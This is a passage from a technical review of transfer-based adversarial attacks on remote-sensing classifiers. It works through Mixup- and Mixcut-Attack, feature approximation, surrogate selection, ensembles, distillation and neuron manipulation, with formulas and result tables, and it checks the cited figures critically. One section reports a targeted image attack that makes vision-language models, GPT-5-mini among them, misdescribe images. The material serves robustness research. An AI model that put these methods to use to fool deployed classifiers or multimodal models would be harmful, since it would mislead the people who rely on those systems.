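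An attacker who wants to change an image's features has to decide what to change them into. Xu and Ghamisi use the features of a virtual image $\tilde x$, which should belong to no class. Mixup-Attack makes it by averaging ten training images, each drawn at random from a different class:

$$\tilde x=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i .$$

Mixcut-Attack stitches together ten horizontal strips instead:

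$$\tilde x=\sum_{i=1}^{10}M_i\odot x_i ,$$

where the mask $M_i$ equals 1 in the $i$-th strip and 0 elsewhere. On AID, where images are 600 pixels high, each of the ten images contributes 60 rows. The averaging extends mixup, a training technique in which Zhang and colleagues blended pairs of images together with their labels. The attack needs only the blended image.

Averaging ten unrelated images removes most of the contrast and leaves a greyish haze with faint edges. If the images' pixel values vary independently, the standard deviation falls to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 32%, of its original size. Mixcut instead keeps the full contrast and texture of each strip, but adds nine straight seams.

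Both pictures can include the attacked image's own class. UC Merced has 21 classes and the mixture draws on ten, so this happens often, and a tenth of the virtual image then comes from that class. Xu and Ghamisi expect the attack to improve as more classes enter the mixture, and they chose ten empirically.

The attack compares the features of the image and the virtual image at the surrogate's first pooling layer. Number the values in that layer's feature maps from 1 to $n$, and write $a_j$ for the $j$-th value from the image and $b_j$ for the matching value from the virtual image. The feature loss is

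$$\mathcal L_{mix}=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\log\frac{a_j}{b_j} .$$

Apart from the minus sign, the sum has the form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The attack raises its loss $\mathcal L_{mix}$ at every step, so the minus sign is needed to lower the divergence and bring the image's features closer to those of the virtual image.

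For example, suppose a layer has only three feature values, which are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the image and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for the virtual image. The divergence is 0.373, so $\mathcal L_{mix}=-0.373$. If a perturbation changes the image's values to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.117 and $\mathcal L_{mix}$ rises to −0.117.

These values sum to one, as probabilities must, but raw feature maps generally don't, and the published formula doesn't rescale them. If an attacker applies it to raw positive values, each term has the form $a\log(a/b)$, which is smallest at $a=b/e$ rather than at $a=b$. The attack would still push the image away from its own features, but toward the virtual image's features at about 37% of their strength, a weaker target than Xu and Ghamisi describe.

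Matching the virtual image's features doesn't require the surrogate to make an error, so Xu and Ghamisi add the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true label:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{mix}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{ce}.$$

The weight $\beta$ is 0.0005 for Mixup-Attack and 0.005 for Mixcut-Attack. These small values make sense given the size of the feature loss. It sums over all 262,144 values that ResNet18's first pooling layer outputs for a 256 × 256 image, whereas the cross-entropy has a single term for the true class.

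The full algorithm is short:

1. Build $\tilde x$ from the training images. Start with $x_0=x$.
2. Pass $x_t$ through the surrogate, and compute $\mathcal L_{mix}$ from its first pooling layer and $\mathcal L_{ce}$ from its output.
3. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal L$ with respect to the image, and use it in Xu and Ghamisi's version of the momentum update to obtain $x_{t+1}$.
4. Repeat from the second step until the image has had five updates.

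The attacker needs a surrogate and labelled images from ten classes, but no output from the victim.

### How much the feature loss adds

Xu and Ghamisi added the parts one at a time, with ResNet18 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim. The table gives raw success rates in per cent. With no attack, Inception-v3 mislabels 3.72% of the UC Merced test images and 7.02% of those from AID.

| Parts of the attack | Mixup, UC Merced | Mixup, AID | Mixcut, UC Merced | Mixcut, AID |
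|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 31.71 | 56.40 | 31.71 | 56.40 |
| With the feature loss | 64.57 | 64.54 | 43.05 | 61.28 |
| With the feature loss and momentum | 70.86 | 77.00 | 64.29 | 76.52 |

The Mixup-Attack results on UC Merced best support the shallow-feature argument. The feature loss alone doubled the success rate, from 31.71% to 64.57%, and momentum added only six more points. On AID, however, the feature loss added eight points and momentum added twelve. Momentum also added more than the feature loss in both Mixcut columns.

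The order of the additions makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed. Xu and Ghamisi did not test cross-entropy with momentum but without the feature loss, which is essentially MI-FGSM. In the aircraft tests described earlier, momentum alone more than doubled the transfer of an iterative attack from VGG-16 to ResNet-34. They also did not compare their attack with MI-FGSM, so its lead over the other methods reflects momentum as well as the feature loss. Since they chose $\beta$ by testing this same pair of networks, an attacker facing an unfamiliar victim might do somewhat worse.

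Their experiments on segmentation networks, which label every pixel, isolate the effect of the feature loss better. With FCN-8s as the surrogate and SegNet as the victim, Mixup-Attack's feature loss raised the share of mislabelled pixels in aerial images of Vaihingen from 24.57% to 70.20%, and adding momentum raised it only to 71.64%. On satellite images of Zurich, the corresponding figures were 18.11%, 52.16% and 52.37%. A pixel's label may depend more directly on local texture than a whole scene's label does, which would make an early layer a better layer to attack.

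Mixcut-Attack did less well on segmentation, reaching 44.31% on Vaihingen. Xu and Ghamisi suggest that stitching disturbs the spatial distribution of the pixels without changing their values. This could mislead a network that gives one label to the whole image but have less effect on one that labels each pixel.

The two attacks also respond differently to $\beta$, the weight on the cross-entropy loss. Mixup-Attack worked best with a small $\beta$, especially on UC Merced. Mixcut-Attack's success rate rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off above 0.005. Mixcut-Attack therefore depends more on the cross-entropy loss, which agrees with the smaller gain from its feature loss in the ablation.

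The feature loss weakens the attack when the surrogate is the victim model itself. On UC Merced, with ResNet18 as both surrogate and victim, I-FGSM succeeded every time, whereas Mixup-Attack succeeded in about 83% of cases and Mixcut-Attack in 97%. Xu and Ghamisi attribute the drop to $\mathcal L_{mix}$, which doesn't push directly towards a wrong label. Fu and colleagues raise much the same objection to putting internal losses in the gradient. The objection matters less for a black-box attacker, because the same feature loss strengthened the attack on Inception-v3.

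### The UAE-RS benchmark

Anyone can repeat part of this experiment without running an attack, because the UAE-RS images are public. IARAI, the Vienna institute where Xu and Ghamisi worked, offers the images and code on its *UAE-RS* page. Xu and Ghamisi made the scene images with Mixcut-Attack on ResNet18. The collection's smaller segmentation part contains ten large images that they altered with Mixup-Attack on FCN-8s.

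The next table shows the accuracy of eight of the sixteen scene classifiers, in per cent, before and after the attack.

| Network | UC Merced, original | UC Merced, UAE-RS | AID, original | AID, UAE-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.28 | 30.86 | 89.74 | 18.26 |
| VGG16 | 93.04 | 19.52 | 90.00 | 13.46 |
| Inception-v3 | 96.28 | 24.86 | 92.98 | 23.48 |
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 95.90 | 2.95 | 94.76 | 0.02 |
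| ResNet101 | 95.80 | 28.10 | 92.92 | 9.74 |
| DenseNet121 | 97.04 | 17.14 | 95.50 | 10.16 |
| DenseNet201 | 97.33 | 26.38 | 96.30 | 9.60 |
| RegNetX-16GF | 97.90 | 34.86 | 95.84 | 13.34 |

DenseNet121's accuracy on AID falls from 95.50% to 10.16%, although the attack used no information from that network. Accuracy drops sharply for every network, but by different amounts. ResNet18 classifies only one of the 5,000 AID images correctly, while Inception-v3 classifies more than a thousand correctly. If a shared weakness in the networks' first layers were the only cause, the results should be closer together. The cross-entropy term, which works through all of ResNet18's layers, may account for some of the gap.

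The 24.86% accuracy listed for Inception-v3 on UC Merced conflicts with the ablation. It implies an error rate of 75.14%, but Mixcut-Attack's error rate in the ablation is 64.29% with the same surrogate and victim. The two sets of results agree for the other victims they share. If 75.14% is correct, momentum added 32 points to Mixcut-Attack on UC Merced instead of 21.

Xu and Ghamisi conclude that deeper networks generally resist the attack better. Some comparisons within a network family support this. On UC Merced, DenseNet201 keeps nine points more accuracy than DenseNet121, but on AID it does slightly worse. AlexNet, which has only eight layers with weights, keeps more accuracy than twelve of the other fifteen networks on both datasets. Its design also differs greatly from that of the surrogate, ResNet18, so similarity to the surrogate is at least as good an explanation as depth.

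UAE-RS is limited as a test of robustness for the same reason. Its images are fixed, so they measure resistance to only one attack, at one strength, from one surrogate, ResNet18. A network may do well because it differs from ResNet18, and an attacker with a better-matched surrogate could still fool it. A researcher who makes a new random split of UC Merced or AID will also probably train on the unaltered originals of some UAE-RS images, so the resulting accuracy won't be comparable with the published figures.

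### Feature approximation with one or several surrogates

Mixup and Mixcut are two ways to choose the virtual image. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Adversarial Examples Against Remote Sensing Scene Classification via Feature Approximation*, treat the choice more generally. Their attack, FA, changes an image so that its features approximate those of a virtual image designed to belong to no category. In outline, an attack of this kind looks for

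$$\min_{x'}\;D\big(f_s(x'),\,f_s(\tilde x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon ,$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $f_s$ gives the surrogate's features for an image, and $D$ is some measure of the difference between two sets of features. With a KL-type $D$ and an average of ten images as $\tilde x$, this is the feature part of Mixup-Attack.

Zhu and colleagues argue that attacking features should be especially effective on overhead scenes, because classifying them relies mainly on spatial and textural information. They tested FA with both virtual images made by data augmentation and featureless images. With a featureless target, the attack is meant to erase what the surrogate detects without putting anything specific in its place. Mixup's low-contrast average is fairly close to such a target, so some of Mixup-Attack's success may come from suppressing texture rather than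 from importing the features of other classes. That would be consistent with its larger gain from the feature loss, compared with Mixcut, whose strips keep their texture.

The multi-model version, MFA, uses several surrogates to improve transfer. The simplest way to combine $m$ of them is to add up the differences,

$$\min_{x'}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}D\big(f_j(x'),\,f_j(\tilde x)\big),$$

so that a perturbation scores well only if it changes the features of most of the networks. This serves the same purpose as averaging gradients over transformed copies, but the variety now comes from networks that really do differ. The attacker has to train or obtain all of them. Another option is to train a single surrogate on the features of several networks, as in DMFAA, a distillation-based attack.

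On UC Merced and AID, Zhu and colleagues report that MFA's success rate exceeded that of existing advanced untargeted black-box attacks by an average of over 15%. This gain could come from using features, from using several surrogates, or both. Xu and Ghamisi note that earlier work in general computer vision had already found that using several surrogates improves transfer, so an attack with several has an advantage over an attack with one, whichever layers they use. Comparing FA with Mixup-Attack on the same single surrogate, or MFA with an output-based attack on the same group of surrogates, would show more clearly how much features contribute.

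Feature approximation (FA) also extends easily to targeted attacks, in which the attacker replaces the virtual image with a real image of the desired class. To make a classifier label a forest as an airport, for instance, the attacker moves the forest's features towards those of an airport. Zhu and colleagues report that FA outperformed several existing targeted white-box attacks. Mixup-Attack, by contrast, was weaker than I-FGSM in untargeted white-box tests. One difference is that a real airport image has features that the network associates with a definite label, whereas a blend of ten classes does not. White-box success is weak evidence of transfer, though, because the attacker works directly on the victim model.

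*FFA* (2024) uses the same principle to attack object detectors, which locate and name individual objects, by approximating features in the foreground of the image. Its premise is that attacks based on a detector's predictions transfer poorly because they miss the weaknesses detectors share.

Wang, Fang and Hu (2025), in *Ppca*, combine feature approximation with what they call precise perturbation in a black-box attack on remote-sensing image classifiers. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, write that a feature-approximation framework by Wang and colleagues, apparently this one, makes perturbations more precise and improves their transfer between models. They place it in a line of work that began with Xu and Ghamisi and continued with targeted universal examples by Bai and colleagues.

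### Suppressing the features of the true class

An attacker can also push the features away from their original values without using a virtual image. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation*. They object that Mixup-Attack and feature approximation do not ensure that the features of the true class become weaker, and that both attacks ignore differences in importance between channels.

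Their attack is for hyperspectral images, which record each pixel in dozens or hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. The classifiers label one pixel at a time, using the 32 × 32-pixel window around it, so the task differs from scene classification. But the feature loss requires nothing specific to hyperspectral data.

Let $X_{k,i}$ be the $i$-th value in channel $k$ for the original image, and $A_{k,i}$ the corresponding value for the altered one. The attack raises

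$$L_F=\sum_k W_k\,\frac{\sum_i(A_{k,i}-\lambda X_{k,i})^2}{\sum_i\big(|A_{k,i}|+|\lambda X_{k,i}|+o\big)},\qquad \lambda=1.2,$$

where $o$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $\lambda$ determines the direction of the change. Suppose that a feature has the value 5. With $\lambda=1$, lowering it to 4 and raising it to 6 increase the squared difference equally, so the attack might strengthen the very feature it should weaken. With $\lambda=1.2$, the reference value is 6 and the squared difference starts at 1. Lowering the feature to 4 increases the difference to 4, whereas raising it to 6 reduces it to zero. The gradient therefore favours lowering strong features.

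The weight $W_k$ is the variance of channel $k$ divided by the total variance of all channels. Liu, Zhu and colleagues focus the attack on high-variance channels because they regard these as having the greatest effect on the label. They also add a cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.03 because they argue that pooling discards information and that some intermediate features have little connection to the true class. Xu and Ghamisi had added the same loss for a similar reason.

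Their choice of layer fits the argument for shallow features less well. They list four depths in each surrogate and use the third, which in ResNet-18 is the sixth of eight blocks. This is well past the first pooling layer, but the results can't be compared directly with Mixup-Attack because the data and loss differ.

The attack also transforms the image before each gradient calculation. It divides the image into 27 blocks, with three parts along each spatial dimension and three along the spectrum, then applies a random operation, such as a flip or a rescaling, to each block without changing the order of the blocks. It averages gradients over ten copies transformed this way. SIA, an existing method, transforms blocks similarly but doesn't divide the spectrum or use a feature loss.

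The table gives accuracy in per cent on the HoustonU 2018 dataset, which has 48 bands and 20 classes. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Every attack uses momentum and a ResNet-18 surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | VGG-11 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42 | 98.67 | 98.66 | 98.61 | 98.63 |
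| MI-FGSM | 1.75 | 57.16 | 54.04 | 59.96 | 48.37 |
| BSR | 15.72 | 45.66 | 46.14 | 45.73 | 36.37 |
| SIA | 2.73 | 37.46 | 35.17 | 42.54 | 32.46 |
| Spectral blocks and feature loss | 9.11 | 33.58 | 31.93 | 41.36 | 30.58 |

The full attack lowers the victims' accuracy by 18 to 24 points more than MI-FGSM does, but SIA alone achieves most of that. Dividing the spectrum and adding the feature loss contribute one to four points combined. With VGG-11 as the surrogate and a single FGSM step, the advantage over SIA is larger, at seven to nine points for the same budget. As with Mixup-Attack, the attack that transfers best is not the strongest against its own surrogate. ResNet-18 keeps 9.11% accuracy under the full attack, compared with 1.75% under MI-FGSM.

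## Choosing and training the surrogate model

An attacker has to choose a surrogate before knowing the victim model, and this choice can matter more than the choice of attack. In 2022, Xu and Ghamisi ran every attack on four surrogates. The table gives each surrogate's raw success rates in per cent for plain I-FGSM on AID, against five victims that never served as surrogates.

| Surrogate | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | ResNet101 | DenseNet201 | RegNetX-16GF |
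|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 54.82 | 61.28 | 45.22 | 36.92 | 34.98 |
| ResNet18 | 71.18 | 56.40 | 69.02 | 71.64 | 60.48 |
| DenseNet121 | 63.20 | 51.94 | 62.06 | 73.94 | 56.20 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 44.08 | 43.16 | 38.94 | 28.60 | 36.04 |

Changing only the surrogate raises the same attack's success rate against DenseNet201 from 28.60% to 73.94%. Keeping ResNet18 as the surrogate and replacing I-FGSM with Mixcut-Attack makes a smaller difference, raising the success rate from 71.64% to 90.40%.

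### What the attacker has to guess

The attacker has to guess the victim's architecture, its training images, its list of classes, and the weights from which its training started.

Choosing a surrogate from the victim's architecture family doesn't reliably improve transfer. DenseNet121 is the best surrogate for its larger relative DenseNet201, but ResNet18 does almost as well. RegNetX-400MF does badly even against RegNetX-16GF, which ResNet18 fools far more often. Transfer also depends on direction. I-FGSM examples built on AlexNet fooled RegNetX-400MF in 50.96% of cases, but those built on RegNetX-400MF fooled AlexNet in only 27.94%. An attacker who can't identify the victim may therefore do best with a surrogate that transfers well in general. To find one, the attacker could train a few other networks as stand-in victims and see which surrogate's examples fool most of them.

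The surrogate's list of classes matters most for attacks that use cross-entropy, because the surrogate needs an output for the image's true label. Unlike UC Merced, AID has no class for chaparral, and it has a class for airports rather than single airplanes. An attacker with a surrogate trained on AID would have to pick the nearest AID label for some UC Merced images, or attack the surrogate's internal features, which requires no label. A targeted attacker also has a problem if the victim has no class for the desired label.

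The starting weights are often the easiest guess, since so many scene classifiers start from the same few public ImageNet models.

### The same training images

Most experiments remove the uncertainty about the victim's training data by training the surrogate on the same data. Xu and Ghamisi describe only one training set for each dataset, so the victims apparently learned from the same 5,000 AID images as the surrogates. *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* describes the attacker in a transfer attack as training the surrogate on the target model's training data.

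That is a strong assumption for an attack that supposedly needs little or no knowledge of the victim. Two networks trained on the same images learn the same labelling conventions and the same chance patterns in the sample. If most of the ponds in the training half happened to have a bluish cast, both networks might rely on it, and a perturbation that removed the cast would fool both. A mapping agency's classifier, trained on the agency's own images and classes, would not share that weakness, so success rates measured on a common split are probably too high for such a victim. To measure the effect, an experimenter could train the surrogate and the victim on separate halves of the training images, then train both on the same half and compare the success rates.

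In general computer vision, *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) considers attackers who lack this information. It trains a "universal surrogate" for victims whose training dataset is unknown, using a collection of networks and datasets to simulate them. An inner loop changes images to raise the entropy of the surrogate's prediction, which makes the surrogate less certain of any class and requires no true label. An outer loop then tests those images on the simulated victims and adjusts the surrogate's weights so that the next images fool them more often, rather than training the surrogate to classify.

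### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also spread the risk of a bad guess over several surrogates, as in the multi-model attack MFA. The simplest ensemble averages the losses of $S$ surrogates, which also averages their gradients:

$$\bar g=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_x J(\theta_s,x,y).$$

The attack then takes an ordinary FGSM, PGD or momentum step along $\bar g$.

In the earlier linear example, the signs of the surrogate's weights $(0.5,-0.3,0.2,0.1)$ matched those of the victim's $(0.4,-0.1,-0.2,0.3)$ except on the third pixel value. Suppose the attacker adds a second surrogate with weights $(0.3,-0.2,-0.4,0.2)$ and averages the two. The average is $(0.4,-0.25,-0.1,0.15)$, and all its signs match the victim's. A step of 0.1 now lowers the victim's margin by 0.10, the full white-box effect, instead of 0.06. An ensemble helps only when its members make different mistakes, because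 if the second surrogate had also had a positive third weight, the average would have kept the wrong sign there and the attack would have been no stronger.

Averaging the losses has the same drawback as averaging over mixed copies. Cross-entropy gives little weight to a network that is still sure of the true class, because the gradient scales roughly with $1-p_y$. If one surrogate still gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the surrogate that the attack has already fooled contributes about nine times as much to the average. The attacker can instead average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. The gradient then becomes

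$$-\nabla_x\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s p_y^{(s)}\Big)=\sum_s\frac{p_y^{(s)}}{\sum_r p_y^{(r)}}\,\nabla_x J(\theta_s,x,y),$$

which gives more weight to the surrogates that still recognise the image. In the example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the two contributions become about equal. Xiong and colleagues address a related problem, the variance between the surrogates' gradients, with a method that reduces this variance to make the updates more stable.

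*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) directly tests ensembles on overhead images, but its victims are vision-language models rather than conventional scene classifiers. These models take an image and a written question and answer in text. The surrogates are five CLIP-type image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers comparable with those for a written description. The team ran an existing targeted attack, AttackVLM, on each encoder alone and on all five together, aiming to make the victim describe one image as if it were another. An attack counted as successful if a language model gave the two resulting descriptions a similarity score above 0.5.

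The table gives success rates in per cent. GeoChat and TeoChat are models built for remote sensing, and GPT-5-mini is a general commercial model.

| Victim | UC Merced images, best single surrogate | UC Merced images, ensemble | SIRI-WHU images, best single surrogate | SIRI-WHU images, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 16.0 | 30.2 | 20.8 | 39.8 |
| TeoChat | 23.0 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 54.6 |
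| GPT-5-mini | 11.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The ensemble beats the best single encoder in five of the six comparisons, and an attacker without access to the victim wouldn't know which encoder was best. The exception is GPT-5-mini on UC Merced images, where the two smallest encoders reached 11.0% and 11.8% alone and the three largest between 2.4% and 4.6%, so averaging all five may have diluted the useful gradients. Ensembles also need more computation. *GeoThreat* uses 300 steps with five encoders, so it computes 1,500 encoder gradients per image.

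### Distilling a surrogate from another architecture

*Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Peng, Zhou and Wu, May 2025) proposes DMFAA, an attack meant to get some of the variety of an ensemble from one surrogate. DMFAA first trains a ResNet50 to imitate a network of a very different design, then attacks the ResNet50's internal features.

The other design is Mamba, a state-space model. While a vision transformer compares image patches with one another, Mamba processes them in sequence and keeps a running summary of them, so distant parts of the image can affect one another. Peng and colleagues found that Mamba withstood multi-step white-box attacks better than the convolutional networks they tested, but was slightly more vulnerable to a large single FGSM step. They expect a surrogate that imitates Mamba to be harder to fool, so the perturbations that fool it should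 be stronger.

The training method is knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's probabilities as well as from the true labels. The probabilities carry extra information. A teacher that gives an image 70% for medium residential and 25% for dense residential tells the student which classes look alike to it. DMFAA uses two teachers, the network Mamba-l ($T_1$) and an already trained ResNet50 ($T_2$). The student minimises

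$$\mathcal L_s=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_{T_1})+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_{T_2})+\mathcal L_{CE},$$

where $p_s$ is the student's vector of class probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on the true labels. The weights are $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$.

This loss compares only the student's outputs with Mamba's, so any resemblance between their inner layers arises indirectly. Peng and colleagues nevertheless say that the student learns Mamba's features.

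To build the attack, DMFAA estimates which values in one of the student's shallow layers matter to the label. It averages over two kinds of altered copy so that the estimate doesn't depend on the details of one image:

- **Wavelet copies.** The method sets about 5% of the pixels to zero and applies a wavelet transform, which splits the image into a coarse version and several sets of fine detail. It multiplies each value of the coarse version by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, then reassembles the image. Peng and colleagues associate this coarse content with features that different networks share.
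- **White-box copies.** The method adds the student's own normalised loss gradient to the original image, recomputing it at each new copy. These copies should bring out features specific to the architecture.

For each copy, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and multiplies it by the original image's feature values $f_k(x)$. It sums the products over the wavelet copies to get $G_1$ and over the white-box copies to get $G_2$, then combines them with weights $a$ and $b$:

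$$G=a\,\frac{G_1}{\|G_1\|}+b\,\frac{G_2}{\|G_2\|}.$$

The attack raises the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}\big(T(x_{adv}),y\big)+\eta\sum_j G_j\,f_{k,j}(x_{adv}),\qquad \eta=3,$$

where $T$ applies the random rotations and other transformations described earlier. It uses momentum, 30 steps of size 1, and a budget of 16 out of 255.

For example, suppose the layer outputs $f_1=2$ and $f_2=1$, with loss gradients of −0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives weights of −1.0 and 0.3. Increasing $-1.0f_1+0.3f_2$ pushes $f_1$ down and $f_2$ up, with over three times as much weight on $f_1$. The attack therefore concentrates on features that are both strong in the original image and important to the label.

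In an ablation with ResNet152 as the surrogate, Peng and colleagues found that the white-box copies improved the attack, even though they argue that perturbing architecture-specific features leads to overfitting. Combining both kinds of copy with the image transformations worked best on AID and UC Merced. Changing the coarse content of the wavelet copies gave an average success rate of 52.01% on UC Merced, compared with 49.68% for changing the whole image and about 47% for changing only fine detail. This agrees with the earlier finding that smoother perturbations transfer better, though the gain is small.

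### How much the teacher adds

A separate ablation tests the distillation using a plain momentum attack without the feature loss. All students, including the undistilled baseline, are ResNet50s. The distilled students each have a ResNet50 as teacher $T_2$ and differ only in $T_1$. The table gives success rates in per cent against five of the thirteen victims and the average over all thirteen.

| $T_1$ teacher | ResNet50 | VGG | ViT | Mamba-b | Mamba-l | Mean of 13 |
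|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 72.67 | 68.67 | 55.33 | 22.67 | 18.00 | 53.82 |
| ViT | 56.33 | 73.67 | 58.00 | 25.00 | 22.00 | 54.46 |
| ResNet18 | 64.33 | 83.67 | 56.00 | 24.67 | 23.67 | 58.56 |
| Mamba-l | 67.33 | 79.67 | 58.67 | 33.67 | 30.00 | 61.74 |

A Mamba teacher adds 7.9 points on average, while a ResNet18 teacher, which brings no new architecture, adds 4.7. More than half of Mamba's gain may therefore come from distillation itself, perhaps because training on softer targets gives the student smoother gradients. A vision transformer (ViT) teacher adds only 0.6 points despite its new architecture. The ViT was a less accurate classifier than Mamba-l on all three datasets (78.67% against 98.00% on AID, for instance), so its small gain may reflect its quality as a teacher.

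The results for different weights also cast doubt on whether imitating Mamba was the main cause of the improvement. If it were, a tenfold increase in Mamba's weight, $\lambda_1$, should have had some effect, but with $\lambda_2$ at 0.1, success rates stayed about the same whether $\lambda_1$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 5. Lowering $\lambda_2$ from 0.9 to 0.1 helped, which suggests that a ResNet50 student gains little from copying another ResNet50 closely.

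### A teacher that is also a victim

Peng and colleagues use Mamba-l as both a teacher and a victim in DMFAA. They do not say whether the two are the same trained network, and their paper links to no code that would show this.

If the two networks are the same, the attacker needed the victim's class probabilities for the training images to train the student, so the Mamba-l results would not be query-free. If the two networks were trained separately, the attacker needed no contact with the victim but still benefited from guessing its architecture correctly. Either way, the results against Mamba-l do not predict success against a Mamba victim that the attacker knows nothing about.

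There is little sign of a large leak in the results. With the Mamba-l teacher, success rose by 12 points against Mamba-l and by 11 against Mamba-b, a victim from the same family that was not used as a teacher. The difference is about three images if the test set had 300, which would fit the ablation's rates, all multiples of a third of a point. In the full attack on AID, Mamba-b was easier to fool than Mamba-l. This comparison can't rule out a leak, because Mamba-b may resemble Mamba-l closely enough to share most of the benefit.

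ResNet50 is also both $T_2$ and a victim, but success against it fell from 72.67% to 67.33% when the attacker used the Mamba-taught student. Without ResNet50 and Mamba-l, distillation with Mamba raises average success against the remaining eleven victims by 8.8 points, slightly more than the gain across all thirteen. The gain is 8.5 points if Mamba-b is also excluded. The evidence that distillation improves transfer therefore doesn't depend on the models that fill both roles, although the claim of success against Mamba does.

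### Public pretrained models as surrogates

Distillation requires remote-sensing images and labels, but *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, January 2025) showed that an attacker may need neither. The attacker downloads a public ImageNet model and guesses that the victim's owner started from the same one. Owners often freeze the backbone, which is most of the model, and retrain only the last layer or few layers on their own images. An attacker who guesses correctly then holds nearly all of the victim's weights without ever having had access to the victim. Bai and colleagues call this a grey-box setting, which is a fair description when the guess is right.

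Their method, adversarial neuron manipulation, ignores labels. It picks one value $\phi$ (a neuron) in the backbone's final feature vector and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that drives it far above its normal range on any image:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D}\big[(t-\phi(x+\delta))^2\big],\qquad \epsilon=16/255.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a set of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and the target value $t$ is the neuron's mean plus ten standard deviations. The attacker adds the resulting universal perturbation to every aerial image.

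The last layer of the victim explains why this works. For a ResNet, the score of class $i$ is $z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}h_j+b_i$, where $h$ is the feature vector and only $W$ and $b$ are new. If the perturbation raises $h_j$ by $\Delta$ and leaves the rest alone, a wrong class $i$ overtakes the true class $y$ once

$$(W_{ij}-W_{yj})\,\Delta>z_y-z_i .$$

The attacker doesn't know $W$, but some class will have the largest weight on neuron $j$, and a big enough $\Delta$ makes the classifier predict that class for nearly every image. In a test on one ResNet50 neuron, accuracy fell to 5.33%, close to the roughly 4.8% that a classifier would get by giving all UC Merced images the same label. Much larger target values worked less well. With $t=5000$, accuracy was 18.38%, presumably because no permitted perturbation can come near that value.

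A stronger version raises twelve neurons together. It starts with one and repeatedly adds the neuron that has the most mutual information with those already chosen, on the assumption that strongly related neurons matter more to the network. The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy on AID under this version, averaged over ten perturbations. The victims are classifiers with retrained last layers.

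| Victim | No attack | Perturbation from its own backbone | From ResNet18 | From VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.66 | 5.42 | same backbone | 38.02 |
| ResNet50 | 90.44 | 6.82 | 19.95 | 38.08 |
| VGG11 | 89.80 | 16.14 | 19.50 | 18.90 |
| VGG19 | 87.40 | 8.93 | 47.40 | same backbone |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.98 | not tested | 21.20 | 44.63 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 88.92 | not tested | 36.62 | 40.50 |

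When the attacker guesses the backbone correctly, using several neurons selected by mutual information lowers accuracy on AID by 80.0 points on average. Selecting them at random lowers it by 77.5 points, so mutual information adds only 2.5. Using a single neuron lowers accuracy by 69.7 points. On UC Merced, Bai and colleagues report an average fall of 75.96 points, but they list the fall for VGG19 as 79.49 points, although its accuracy drops from 91.33% to 16.84%, a fall of 74.49. Correcting this error brings the average to 74.7.

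The attack also works when the surrogate and victim have different backbones, though less well than the paper claims. Bai and colleagues report average drops in accuracy of about 48 points on UC Merced and 60 on AID for these cases. Those averages can be reproduced only by counting the blank entry, where surrogate and victim have the same backbone, as a victim with zero accuracy. Without it, the averages over the twenty pairs of different backbones are 39.4 points on UC Merced and 54.0 on AID. These drops are still large for a fixed pattern computed without any overhead images.

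Two features of the experiment limit how far the results generalize. First, all the victims appear to have started from ImageNet weights, so even those with different backbones shared training data with the surrogate. A victim trained only on satellite images might behave differently. Second, the victims' frozen layers kept their pretrained weights. If an owner retrains the whole network, its features move away from those of the public version, and the attacker's neuron may no longer have the same function. Bai and colleagues compare only versions of their own attack, so their tables don't show how an ordinary universal perturbation from the same backbones would perform.

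Shared encoders also coincide with better transfer in change detection, where networks compare two images of one place to find what has changed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports an average success rate of 88.11% for white-box PGD and 4.43% for transfer between models. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two models with the same type of encoder, PVTv2-B2, and the rate in the reverse direction was 12.76%. Plain PGD can therefore transfer very poorly between unrelated models, although change detection is too different from scene classification for these figures to apply directly.

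### Foundation models as victims

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. If many scene classifiers come to depend on a few such models, an attacker will have fewer possible sets of starting weights to guess from.

DMFAA's victim models include two classifiers based on CLIP. Against the transformer version, distillation with Mamba raised the momentum attack's success rate from 41% to 46%. Raw success rates exaggerate the effect of attacks on CLIP models that were already inaccurate. The ResNet50 version labelled only 50.22% of NWPU-RESISC45 images correctly before any attack.

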